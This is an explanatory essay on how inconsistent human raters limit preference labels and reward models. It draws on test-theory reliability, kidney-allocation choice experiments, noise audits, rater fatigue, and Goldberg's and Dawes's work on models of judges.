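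### Repeatability, fit and disagreement

Researchers also call a judge inconsistent when a weighted sum fits the judgments poorly, and they call a group inconsistent when its members disagree. Both problems are easy to confuse with low repeat agreement. Kaufmann and colleagues, for instance, describe linear consistency, R_s, as the reliability of a judge's decisions. But a perfectly repeatable judge can have an R_s of zero. Suppose a rater wants chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones, and scores a sample with equal numbers of all four combinations:

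| Request | Chatbot refuses | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless | 0 | 1 |

Refusals and answers both score 0.5 on average, as do responses to dangerous and harmless requests. Neither cue correlates with the scores, so the best weighted sum of the cues predicts 0.5 for everything and R_s is zero, even though the rater would give exactly the same scores next week.

Disagreement between raters is also separate from inconsistency within one rater. If one rater always picks the longer answer and another always picks the shorter one, they disagree on every pair, but both have perfect repeat agreement. A small experiment in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows a milder version of this pattern. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale, and each saw three pairs again later in the session. They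 gave the same overall rating in 16 of the 24 repeats and never moved by more than one point, but two different raters were more than one point apart 22% of the time. The raters may have remembered some of their earlier ratings, since as few as 12 other pairs separated a pair from its repeat.

### The best a model can do

Classical test theory, which psychologists developed to study exam scores, divides each judgment J into a stable part T and a random deviation e. T is the average judgment the person would give the case over many occasions. Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in J that comes from T. A model that knows only the case cannot predict e, so its predictions M correlate with the judgments only through T:

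corr(M, J) = corr(M, T) × √ρ ≤ √ρ

When judgments have a reliability of 0.78, no model's predictions can correlate more than 0.88 with them. This limit is higher than 0.78 because a model's predictions can be free of the random deviations that a judge's second set of judgments contains.

Reliability also helps explain a low R_s. The average R_s in Kaufmann and colleagues' review was 0.77, so weighted sums accounted for 59% of the variance in judgments. If the judgments had a reliability of 0.78, another 22% was random. The remaining 19% was stable but did not fit a weighted sum of the measured cues. This breakdown is rough, because the two figures come from different sets of studies, but it suggests psychologists who read R_s as repeatability make judges look more erratic than they are.

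For choices between two answers, suppose a rater has a usual verdict on each pair and departs from it with probability ε, independently each time. Two verdicts match if both are usual or both are departures:

repeat agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

If repeat agreement is 68%, then ε(1 − ε) is 0.16 and ε, the chance that a rater departs from their usual verdict, is 0.20. Even a model that correctly predicted every usual verdict would match only 80% of the individual labels.

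That is the optimistic case, because it assumes that every pair is equally hard. If the rater instead always gives the same verdict on 36% of pairs and effectively chooses at random on the rest, repeat agreement is still 68% (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but a perfect model matches only 68% of the labels. Other mixtures fall between these extremes.

| Repeat agreement | ε if all pairs are equally hard | Best possible accuracy, all pairs equally hard | Best possible accuracy, certain pairs and coin tosses |
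|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.03 | 97% | 95% |
| 90% | 0.05 | 95% | 90% |
| 80% | 0.11 | 89% | 80% |
| 68% | 0.20 | 80% | 68% |

A developer whose reward model matches 72% of labels therefore can't tell how good it is without knowing the raters' repeat agreement.

### Professionals who see a case twice

The average reliability of 0.78 across fields comes from Ashton (2000), who reviewed studies in which professionals judged the same cases twice, in conditions reasonably close to their everyday work. Some studies repeated cases within one session, and others repeated the whole task a few days to several months later. Average reliability differed between these two designs, so a developer who repeats pairs only within a session may misjudge how stable raters are from week to week. Ashton found the studies so uneven in approach and quality that he called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

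*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) made the related problem of disagreement between professionals widely known. In a noise audit, an organization gives the same cases to several of its professionals and compares their answers. Kahneman recalled on Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds* that executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters' quotes to differ by about 10%, but the audit found 55%. If two quotes averaged $1,000, they would typically be $550 apart.

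This figure describes differences between underwriters, not how much one underwriter's quote would change if they saw the same file again. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, summarizes the book's terms for the sources of such differences. "Level noise" means that some judges are harsher than others on average. "Pattern noise" means that judges respond differently to particular cases. "Occasion noise" means that the same judge varies from day to day, like a radiologist who reads the same mammogram in two ways. If each judge sees each case only once, the audit can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise.

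Level noise doesn't affect choices between two answers, because a harsh rater is harsh on both. Occasion noise still makes raters seem to disagree more than they do. Suppose two raters each give the same verdict 68% of the time when they see a pair again, and they agree with each other on 60% of pairs. They would agree on only 68% even if their usual verdicts were identical. If their usual verdicts match on a share q of pairs, then 0.60 = 0.68q + 0.32(1 − q), so q is about 78%.

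### Who should get the kidney

Two experiments on kidney transplants are especially relevant to reward modeling, because people chose between two options and the researchers fitted Bradley–Terry models to those choices. In the first, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, and people completed up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize.

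In the larger of two studies, which analyzed 52 people, participants gave their usual verdict more than 99% of the time on pairs that nearly everyone decided the same way, but 86–88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five people never changed a verdict on any repeated pair.

Careless clicking doesn't seem to explain these changes. Participants had to confirm each choice in a window that appeared afterward, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. Leaving out the fastest responses did not make the rest more stable. On the controversial pairs, participants took longer over unusual verdicts than over usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. The closeness of the two patients' scores in a model of the participant's own choices mattered more than the number of features on which the patients differed. One pair differed on all five features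 and still had 99% stability, while on controversial pairs the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Logistic regressions from two sessions of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs, compared with 78% for models of different people. Even models of an artificial judge that applied a fixed rule to the same cases agreed on only 89%, because each session had so few choices.

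In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a much larger version with up to five sessions, usually about two days apart. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three valid sessions. People who drop out or fail attention checks may be less consistent, so an ordinary pool of raters could be less stable than this group.

Each patient had eight features: child dependents, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, expected working hours, drinking, violent crimes, obesity and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six of the 60 pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In the easiest two, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other, while in the hardest two the features split four against four.

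On average, people departed from their usual verdict 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs. These percentages estimate ε, not the share of repeats that disagree. They understate ε a little because the researchers inferred each person's usual verdict from the same responses. Someone who judged a pair six times by tossing a coin would appear to depart from their usual verdict only 34% of the time, on average, instead of 50%.

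People's answers were less stable on pairs that were close calls according to their own fitted weights. People who spread their weight over many features were also less stable, as were slower responders, though only slightly. To study changes in the weights, Keswani and colleagues fitted a model to each session and compared the models' predictions on random pairs. They then split participants at the median on the stability of their answers and, separately, of their fitted models.

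| Verdicts on repeated pairs | Models from session to session | People | What happened to their weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their top feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, starting from more evenly spread weights |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and changed their weights a lot |

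Some of the shifts in the last group are probably not real, because a person with fixed weights whose verdicts flip at random will also produce a different fitted model in each session. The strong upward trend in this group's measure of weight change (r = 0.74) is weak evidence of real change, because the measure is a running total of squared changes and can only rise. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a rank correlation of −0.12), which is better evidence because random flips alone would not make agreement depend on the gap. For three of the four training sessions tested, predictions for people who were unstable in both ways also got worse as more choices separated the test from the training session.

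Instability also made people harder to predict. Bradley–Terry neural networks, each trained on one person's choices, had error rates 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable in both ways than for the group that was stable in both. For a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. The limit that inconsistent answers put on accuracy could produce a large gap by itself. If one group flips 5% of its verdicts and another flips 20%, even perfect models will have error rates 15 points apart.

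An appendix compares participants' accounts of their own judgments with the weights the models had learned for them. Participants who finished all five sessions scored each feature's influence, ranked the features and could also describe their strategy in words. The scores were furthest from the learned weights among people with stable verdicts. These people relied on few features but said that more had mattered, much like the judges in the early studies who overstated minor cues. The difference between groups was of borderline significance (p = 0.05), and the rankings and written descriptions showed no clear difference. The scores also ran only from −3 to 3, so participants could not easily report that one feature had mattered ten times as much as another. The results give no evidence that people with more repeatable judgments have better self-insight.

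### A retest with chatbot answers

Researchers have rarely asked people to compare the same chatbot answers again days later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one small test. Participants compared two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten people returned three days later and judged the same pairs again.

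| First verdict | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

Under the simple flip model, 68% corresponds to an ε of 0.20, about the same as the departure rate at the top of Keswani and colleagues' range. The 68% could easily be off by ten points in either direction, because it comes from so few comparisons and only ten people. The scale also had an option for "about the same", so some changed answers may have been a switch from a preference to "about the same" rather than a reversal.

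Raters repeated their slight preferences less often, as expected if those choices were closer, although a gap this size could be chance. The researchers responded by testing their reward models only on strong preferences, and their own model predicted 72.8% of them. With repeat agreement of 74%, the best possible accuracy would be between 74% and 85%, so that model may be near the limit. Dropping slight preferences raises the limit, but it also removes the cases that could be used to test whether a model recognizes when a choice is close.

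### Error, learning or no preference

A changed verdict can be a mistake, such as a misreading, or it can mean that the rater has learned something. Social Science Space gives the example of a fingerprint analyst. Calling the same print a match one day and inconclusive another is noise if the analyst has only the print to go on, but changing a verdict because of new information is different. People can also change their minds without new information. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation, four of whom changed their opinions during the discussion.

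The order of a rater's repeated answers can help show whether the rater is learning or undecided. A rater who is learning might choose A, A, B, B, B, while an undecided one might choose A, B, A, A, B. Telling them apart takes several repeats of the same comparison, which few preference datasets have. Even a clear trend can be ambiguous. The people in Keswani and colleagues' experiment who came to rely on their top feature may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a developer should trust their later choices. Or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut, in which case the earlier choices are better.

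A rater may also have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should establish whether ratings express preferences before deciding how to combine them. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and call such answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

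In the PRISM dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. They sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A stock greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
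| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

These counts do not show how common each type is among raters in general, because the sample contains only large changes. In a wider set of near-identical prompts and answers, about 20% of pairs differed by at least 15 points. The sorting also depends on the researchers' view of which content could support a real preference. Some of the changes may have been reasonable, because PRISM participants rated several opening answers together, and a greeting might deserve a higher score next to three bad replies than next to three good ones.

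Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B three times out of four may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. The Bradley–Terry model represents this preference as a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. Such a rater would give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time on that pair, even without making any mistakes. The finding that people change their minds most on close calls fits this interpretation. But the same 75% could come from a rater who always picks A when it is on the left and has no preference when it is on the right. Repeating the pair with the positions swapped would distinguish these two explanations.

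Removing inconsistent raters is risky. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, less consistent people gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and excluding them changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is skewed toward permissiveness. The scale may explain part of this, since people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Either way, removing inconsistent raters would also remove many of the more permissive ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether reward models trained on the remaining ratings would be better.

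### Which changes alter the order of rewards

For a reward model, it matters less why verdicts change than whether the changes favor particular answers. Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A with probability p, and a share ε of all labels flips at random. The probability that a label favors A is then

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

As long as ε is below one half, the recorded preference rate rises with p and equals 50% exactly when p does, so the better-liked answer still wins most of its comparisons. When ε is 0.20, a 90% preference becomes 74% and a 60% preference becomes 56%. The score differences shrink, from 2.2 to 1.0 in the first case, but the order stays the same. Developers can recover the order by collecting more labels, about 2.8 times as many for close calls. This is because the margin over 50% is 0.6 times as large, and the number of labels needed grows with the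 inverse square of the margin.

This result holds only if raters flip their verdicts equally often on all content. Suppose raters compare two answers, A and B, with a plain answer C, but never with each other. A should score 2 points above C, and B should score 1 point above it. If A is highly technical and raters flip 30% of their verdicts on it, A's measured advantage over C falls to 0.63. If they never flip their verdicts on B, its advantage stays at 1, so B ranks above A. The reward model will then score technical answers too low, even though no rater is biased against them.

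Fatigue can harm the labels more directly if it changes the cue weights. Suppose fresh raters prefer a short, correct answer to a long, wrong one 55% of the time, while tired raters, who check less and rely more on length, prefer it only 35% of the time. If half the labels come from tired raters, the correct answer wins only 45% of its comparisons, no matter how many labels the developer collects.

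*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a general formula for how raters' condition affects the average preference. If a share f of labels comes from raters whose condition shifts their preference by δ, the average moves from p₀ to p₀ + fδ. In one of the paper's examples, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, so a 50% preference becomes 53% and the score difference changes by about 0.12. A shift that small reverses only near-ties, but it could favor the same kind of answer across many prompts.

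Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of distressing material may also shift their answers together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation does not change the average shift, but a developer who ignores it will be far too confident in the result.

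Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that strained raters come to prefer warm, validating answers. They have no direct evidence of this from preference raters and present it as something to test. Their case rests mainly on reports about content moderators, who do similar work for similar employers. They suggest checking whether ratings drift within sessions and after runs of distressing prompts, which requires timestamps and preferably a record of who gave each label.

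An analyst could run such a test with policy capturing, estimating raters' weights separately for the start and end of their shifts and assigning pairs at random so that the content is comparable. If tiredness only adds random flips, all the weights should shrink by roughly the same factor. If the weight on length stays the same while the weight on visible errors falls, tired raters are rewarding different answers.

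## Why a model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge

A regression fitted to a tired rater's choices still applies the same weights to every answer. In the 1960s several psychologists suspected that this consistency could make such models more accurate than the people whose judgments they were fitted to. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, worked out when the model should be more accurate and tested this on clinical psychologists.

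Goldberg proposed modeling judges who rarely learn whether they were right, in cases without good records of outcomes. One of his examples is a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who estimates from a phone interview how likely the caller is to attempt suicide, and only occasionally hears what happened. With good records, an analyst could fit a formula to the outcomes directly. Psychologists call such a formula actuarial, and Goldberg thought it clearly better than leaving clinicians to combine the cues themselves.

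### Goldberg's condition

To find the model's accuracy, replace the judgments in the lens model equation with the predictions of the judge's own regression. These predictions are an exact weighted sum of the cues, so R_s becomes 1 and the term with C disappears. G stays the same, because it was already based on the regression's predictions. The model's correlation with the criterion is therefore

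r_m = G·R_e

Subtracting the judge's achievement gives the model's advantage:

r_m − r_a = G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The first term is the accuracy the judge loses by departing from their own weighted sum. The second is the accuracy the judge gains because some of those departures reflect valid knowledge, such as a pattern that a weighted sum cannot represent or a cue nobody measured. The model leaves out this knowledge, so it is more accurate than the judge when the first term is larger.

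The rater in the running example weighs length and signs of correctness equally. Replacing the rater's judgments with those of a model of the rater raises the correlation from 0.45 to 0.57, even though the model still gives half its weight to length, which is a useless cue.

Setting the advantage to zero shows how large C must be for the judge to draw level:

C = [G·R_e / √(1 − R_e²)] · √[(1 − R_s) / (1 + R_s)]

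With G at 0.71 and R_s at 0.8, the answer depends heavily on how well the cues predict the criterion.

| Predictability (R_e) | C at which judge and model are equally accurate |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 |

When the measured cues explain nearly all of the criterion, the judge needs to know a great deal about the small remainder to make up for being inconsistent, but a little extra knowledge is enough when the cues explain little. As the judge's consistency (R_s) approaches 1, the judge and the model give nearly the same answers, so neither can be much more accurate than the other.

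The factor 1 − R_s can reflect consistent habits as well as random error. A rater might always mark down answers that open with a greeting, although greetings have nothing to do with quality. If the analyst never recorded greetings, this habit lowers R_s, and the model leaves most of it out. A model can therefore be more accurate than a judge who gives the same answer the same rating every time.

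### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

Goldberg reanalyzed data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics. The patients had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, with roughly half in each group. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic, based on the patient's profile of 11 scores. A weighted sum seemed poorly suited to this task because clinicians believed that the pattern of the scores mattered more than the individual scores.

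For each clinician, Goldberg regressed the ratings on the 11 scores without using the diagnoses. The typical clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions correlated 0.31. His averages for the terms of the equation were 0.68 for G, 0.46 for R_e, 0.77 for R_s and 0.08 for C, which give

0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072 gained from consistency
0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046 lost with the clinicians' other knowledge

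The difference is 0.026, close to the 0.028 that Goldberg reported. The clinicians evidently saw something in the profiles that a weighted sum does not capture, and losing it offset almost two thirds of what the models had gained.

Of the 29 models, 25 (86%) were more accurate than the clinicians they modeled. The largest gain was 0.07 and the largest loss was 0.01. Goldberg then fitted the models on some of the profiles and compared them with the clinicians on the rest.

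| Profiles used to fit each model | Models ahead of their clinician on the other profiles | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 430 | 86% | 0.03 |
| 123 | 79% | 0.02 |
| 86 | 72% | 0.02 |

The improvement is reliable but small. For a normally distributed criterion, raising a judge's correlation with it from 0.28 to 0.31 raises the chance of picking the higher of two cases from 59% to 60%.

The models' advantage also varied between hospitals. In one group of 200 patients, all 29 models beat their clinicians when fitted and tested on the same profiles. In another group of 181 patients, the typical clinician had a correlation of 0.20 and the typical model 0.13. G was 0.24 in that group and C was 0.19, so the clinicians' weights suited these patients poorly, but their departures from those weights were unusually informative.

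### Averaging the judges instead

Goldberg also created a composite judge by averaging all 29 ratings of each profile. The composite had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, while a model of the composite had a slightly lower correlation of 0.33.

| Method | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of the 11 scores, fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |
| Simple actuarial formula | 0.44 |
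| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Composite judge | 0.35 |
| Model of the composite judge | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Least accurate model of a clinician | 0.16 |
| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |

The equation shows why modeling the composite judge did not help. Averaging had already cancelled most of the individual clinicians' random errors, so the composite's R_s was 0.89 and a model could gain only 0.72 × 0.46 × 0.11, or 0.036. Averaging does not cancel knowledge that the clinicians share, and the composite's C was 0.13. The model lost that knowledge, which lowered its accuracy by 0.052.

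In these data, averaging improved on the typical clinician by 0.07 and modeling by 0.03. Averaging takes much more work, since every clinician has to judge every patient. Goldberg suggested modeling the composite when clinicians' time is scarce, because they can stop once they have rated enough cases to fit the model. He also thought that modeling might still improve a composite of only a few judges, whose average would contain more random error.

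A model of the right clinician would have been even more accurate, but nobody could have identified that clinician without the diagnoses. Goldberg found no relationship between consistency (R_s) and accuracy, so choosing a consistent clinician would not have helped. Similarity to the composite was a safer guide. Models of the clinicians who most resembled the composite were about as accurate as it was, while models of the others could be much better or much worse.

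The actuarial formula adds three of the 11 scores and subtracts two others, all with equal weight. No clinician and no model of a clinician matched it. It is therefore better to use trustworthy outcomes when they are available, and a model of the judge only when they are not.

### How large the gain usually is

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined the algebra with results from many studies and concluded that modeling a judge improves the judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. If that is right, people can use the method without checking it in each new case. This matters because the method is most useful where they have nothing to check it against.

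Later reviews measured how much more accurate the model is than the judge. In Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 data, the model's accuracy, G·R_e, averaged 0.64, and the judges' achievement averaged 0.55. The gap depended on the judges and the task.

| Larger advantage for the model | | Smaller advantage for the model | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.11 | Experts | 0.01 |
| Experimenter supplies the cue values | 0.10 | Judges find or infer the cues | 0.05 |
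| Uncorrelated cues | 0.11 | Highly correlated cues | 0.04 |
| Laboratory studies | 0.10 | Field studies | 0.06 |

Models of experts were barely more accurate than the experts themselves. On average, inconsistency lowered the experts' accuracy by about 0.09 (0.68 × 0.74 × 0.17), but knowledge outside the measured cues raised it by about 0.06. Novices had little such knowledge, so their models lost less by leaving it out. In Karelaia and Hogarth's regressions, which took several conditions into account at once, the models' advantage was also smaller where judges had a chance to learn the task. The raw averages show a larger advantage with practice (0.10) than without (0.07), probably because the tasks with practice were more predictable.

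Raters of AI answers mostly fit the right-hand side of the table. They find the cues themselves in ordinary text, where length, detail and confident tone tend to occur together, and some raters are experts.

Kaufmann and Wittmann found an average gain of 0.07 across 52 tasks from 35 studies, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. They left out studies in which judges received feedback. They count 42 of the 52 tasks as successes for the models, but that count seems to include ties. Their tables list a gain in 35 tasks, a loss in 11, and 0.00 in the other six.

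The average gain was 0.00 in medicine, 0.02 in business, 0.11 in education and 0.14 in psychology. The psychology figure depends almost entirely on one study, in which eight students predicted other people's test scores. Kaufmann and Wittmann list gains of 0.73, 0.67, 0.29 and 0.01 for its four tasks, but note that Camerer's review put the gain at 0.08. Without this study, the average for psychology falls to 0.02 and the overall average to 0.06. The differences between fields are therefore weak evidence that some professions benefit more than others.

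The models' gain in accuracy over the judges was larger for novices (0.12) than for experts (0.03), but the confidence intervals overlap. Few of the studies had novices and experts do the same tasks. In one that did, two students and two experts forecast temperature and rain, and the models' gain was 0.00 on all four tasks.

When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and other distortions, the average gain rose to 0.23, and experts now seemed to gain more than novices (0.22 against 0.17). The larger figure is hard to accept, because models help by removing random error from judgments, and correcting for random error gives the judges much of the same benefit. In the related 2013 review, for example, the uncorrected G·R_e was 0.46 and achievement was 0.39. With a reliability of 0.78, correcting for the judges' random error raises achievement to 0.44, so the models' advantage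 shrinks from 0.07 to 0.02 instead of tripling.

Both meta-analyses calculate G·R_e from the same cases that the researchers used to fit the models. This is less serious than it would be for an actuarial formula, because fitting a model of a judge never involves the criterion. But if the judge has valid knowledge about those cases that the cues do not capture, the fitted weights absorb a little of it, and more when there are fewer cases. Karelaia and Hogarth say that only a test on new cases can establish a model's accuracy. When Goldberg tested his models on new cases, their advantage was smaller but did not disappear.

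Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reports that models' predictions are often similar to the experts' own, and cites three studies in which models improved companies' production decisions.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used a larger and more modern dataset, from bail hearings, to train an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. On held-out cases, they estimated that releasing the same share of defendants as the judges did, but choosing those with the lowest predicted risk, would reduce failures to appear by 24.7%. This algorithm learned from outcomes, so it is an actuarial formula and its success is not evidence that models of judges work. But Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and they concluded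 that judges respond to noise as if it were signal. That is close to Goldberg's explanation, though they used machine learning where he used a weighted sum.

### Random weights

A model of a judge might be more accurate than the judge because a weighted sum does well whatever its weights, in which case the judge's principles would deserve no credit. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had argued in 1971 that such judges have good principles but apply them badly. He withdrew this explanation a year later in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), writing "I was wrong," because he had realized that nobody had compared the judges' weights with any others.

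Dawes had an assistant build models with random weights. They put the cues on a common scale and reversed them where necessary, so that a higher value always predicted a higher value of the criterion. Then they drew the size of each weight at random, repeating this 10,000 times for each task. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) reports the average correlations with the criterion for five tasks.

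| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students, predicted by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
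| Value of an ellipse, from its size, shape and grayness | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did better than the judges in four tasks and equally well in the fifth. They did better than the models of the judges in three tasks and worse in two. Equal weights did better than both the judges and their models in all five tasks.

Equal weights beat random ones on average for a mathematical reason. Suppose two uncorrelated cues each correlate 0.3 with the criterion. A model that uses only one therefore correlates 0.3, but the sum of the two correlates 0.6/√2, or 0.42, because it keeps what each cue shares with the criterion while their unrelated parts partly cancel. Likewise, averaging the predictions of random models amounts to using equal weights, so an equal-weights model is more accurate than the typical random model.

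In the ellipse task, the experimenters calculated the true value by multiplying the three properties in pairs and adding the products. A weighted sum still tracked the values closely, because increasing any one property always increased the total. Dawes thought weighted sums work so well in this research because most of the tasks have this feature. For example, a higher aptitude score is a good sign whatever a student's other scores are.

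Averages hide the differences between judges, so these results do not rule out that some judges' weights contain knowledge. Models of Goldberg's clinicians ranged from 0.16 to 0.43, while random weights averaged 0.30 on the same profiles and equal weights reached 0.34. The best clinicians' weights were clearly better than equal weights, and the worst clinicians' weights were worse than random ones. A model reproduces whatever knowledge or misconceptions the judge has. Dawes was not quite ready to give up the idea that such a model distills a judge's expertise.

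### Inconsistent experts in hiring

*Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) repeated the random-weights test with 847 candidates for management jobs, in one dataset from a financial company and two from a food retailer. Psychologists with doctorates had watched the candidates in interviews, group discussions and other exercises. They rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. The criterion was supervisors' later ratings of the candidates' work.

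Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings in several other ways. In one, they drew seven random positive weights and used them for every candidate. In another, they drew new random weights for each candidate, to imitate a judge with no consistent policy. They repeated each procedure 10,000 times.

| Data | Experts' overall rating | Same random weights for everyone | New random weights for each candidate | Equal weights |
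|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial company | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Food retailer, 1980–1988 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Food retailer, 1989–1999 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Consistent random weights beat the experts in 77% of draws at the financial company and in every draw at the retailer. Random weights were also about twice as accurate when they stayed the same for every candidate as when they changed from candidate to candidate. Since both methods used the same ratings and drew weights from the same range, the difference in accuracy must come from consistency.

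Some of the published numbers conflict. In the older retailer data, the experts and the inconsistent weights have the same average correlation, yet the inconsistent weights beat the experts in only 8% of draws. A discrepancy of this kind is too small to explain the gap between 0.16 and 0.34.

More importantly, the comparison shows the value of applying one rule to everybody, but not how erratic any individual psychologist was. Each assessed only about nine to fourteen candidates on average, too few to study each psychologist separately, so Yu and Kuncel pooled their ratings. Two psychologists who each followed a fixed policy could still lower the pooled correlation if their policies differed. The psychologists may also have been at a disadvantage if the companies used their overall ratings to decide whom to hire. Candidates with poor overall ratings would then be missing from the performance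 data, which would weaken the psychologists' correlation more than the formulas'.

The experts still supplied all seven ratings that the formulas used. What they did badly was combine them.

### Choosing the cues and their direction

Consistency is useful only if the rule is roughly right. The random weights in both sets of simulations were only partly random, because people had already chosen the cues and decided whether each should raise or lower the prediction.

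Weighting a cue in the wrong direction can greatly reduce accuracy. With seven uncorrelated cues that should have equal weight, reversing one of them lowers the correlation with the correct sum to 5/7, or 0.71. The correlation drops to 0.33 with three cues and to zero with two.

Irrelevant cues also make an equally weighted sum less accurate. If three cues matter equally and an analyst adds three others unrelated to the criterion, an equally weighted sum of all six correlates √(3/6), or 0.71, with the sum of the right three. With 297 irrelevant cues, the correlation is only 0.10. An AI answer has at least that many countable properties, from the number of commas to the share of long words, so a person or an algorithm has to identify the few that matter before equal weights can work. Equal weights also do badly when one cue should get nearly all the weight, as a serious factual error sometimes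 should.

Dawes summarized the lesson as the need to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". His favorite example was a formula that predicts marital happiness by subtracting how often a couple argues from how often they make love. Among 27 people at the University of Oregon, the difference correlated 0.40 with how happy they said they were, though neither frequency was a statistically significant predictor on its own. The formula required no estimated weights, but someone had to think of the two cues and know which one to subtract.

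Analysts also have to put the cues in a suitable form. Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, based on five financial ratios. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of them classified 72% correctly. Dawes called this the only published exception he knew of to the finding that such models beat their judges. But a few firms had extreme ratios, which made the models describe the officers' judgment badly. When Goldberg rescaled the ratios and fitted the models again, 72% of the models beat their loan officers.

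Finally, the judge's weights must have some validity. In a study by Hillel Einhorn, three pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw on nine scales, and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. The nine scales did predict survival in a regression fitted to the survival times, so the pathologists had noted the relevant features without knowing what they implied for survival. A model of their overall ratings could not correct this, because applying weights consistently does not improve accuracy when G is close to zero. Kaufmann and Wittmann list the model's gain as −0.01.

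### When the judge does better

A judge is most likely to outperform the model by knowing something that the model's cues leave out. Most of the research gives judges little opportunity to use such knowledge. Dawes pointed out that the studies compared people and formulas on the same recorded information, and excluded anything that was hard to record or that depended on the judge being present, such as whether a clinician likes a patient. Raters of AI answers read the whole text, so they may notice a joke in bad taste that a model based on a handful of cues will miss.

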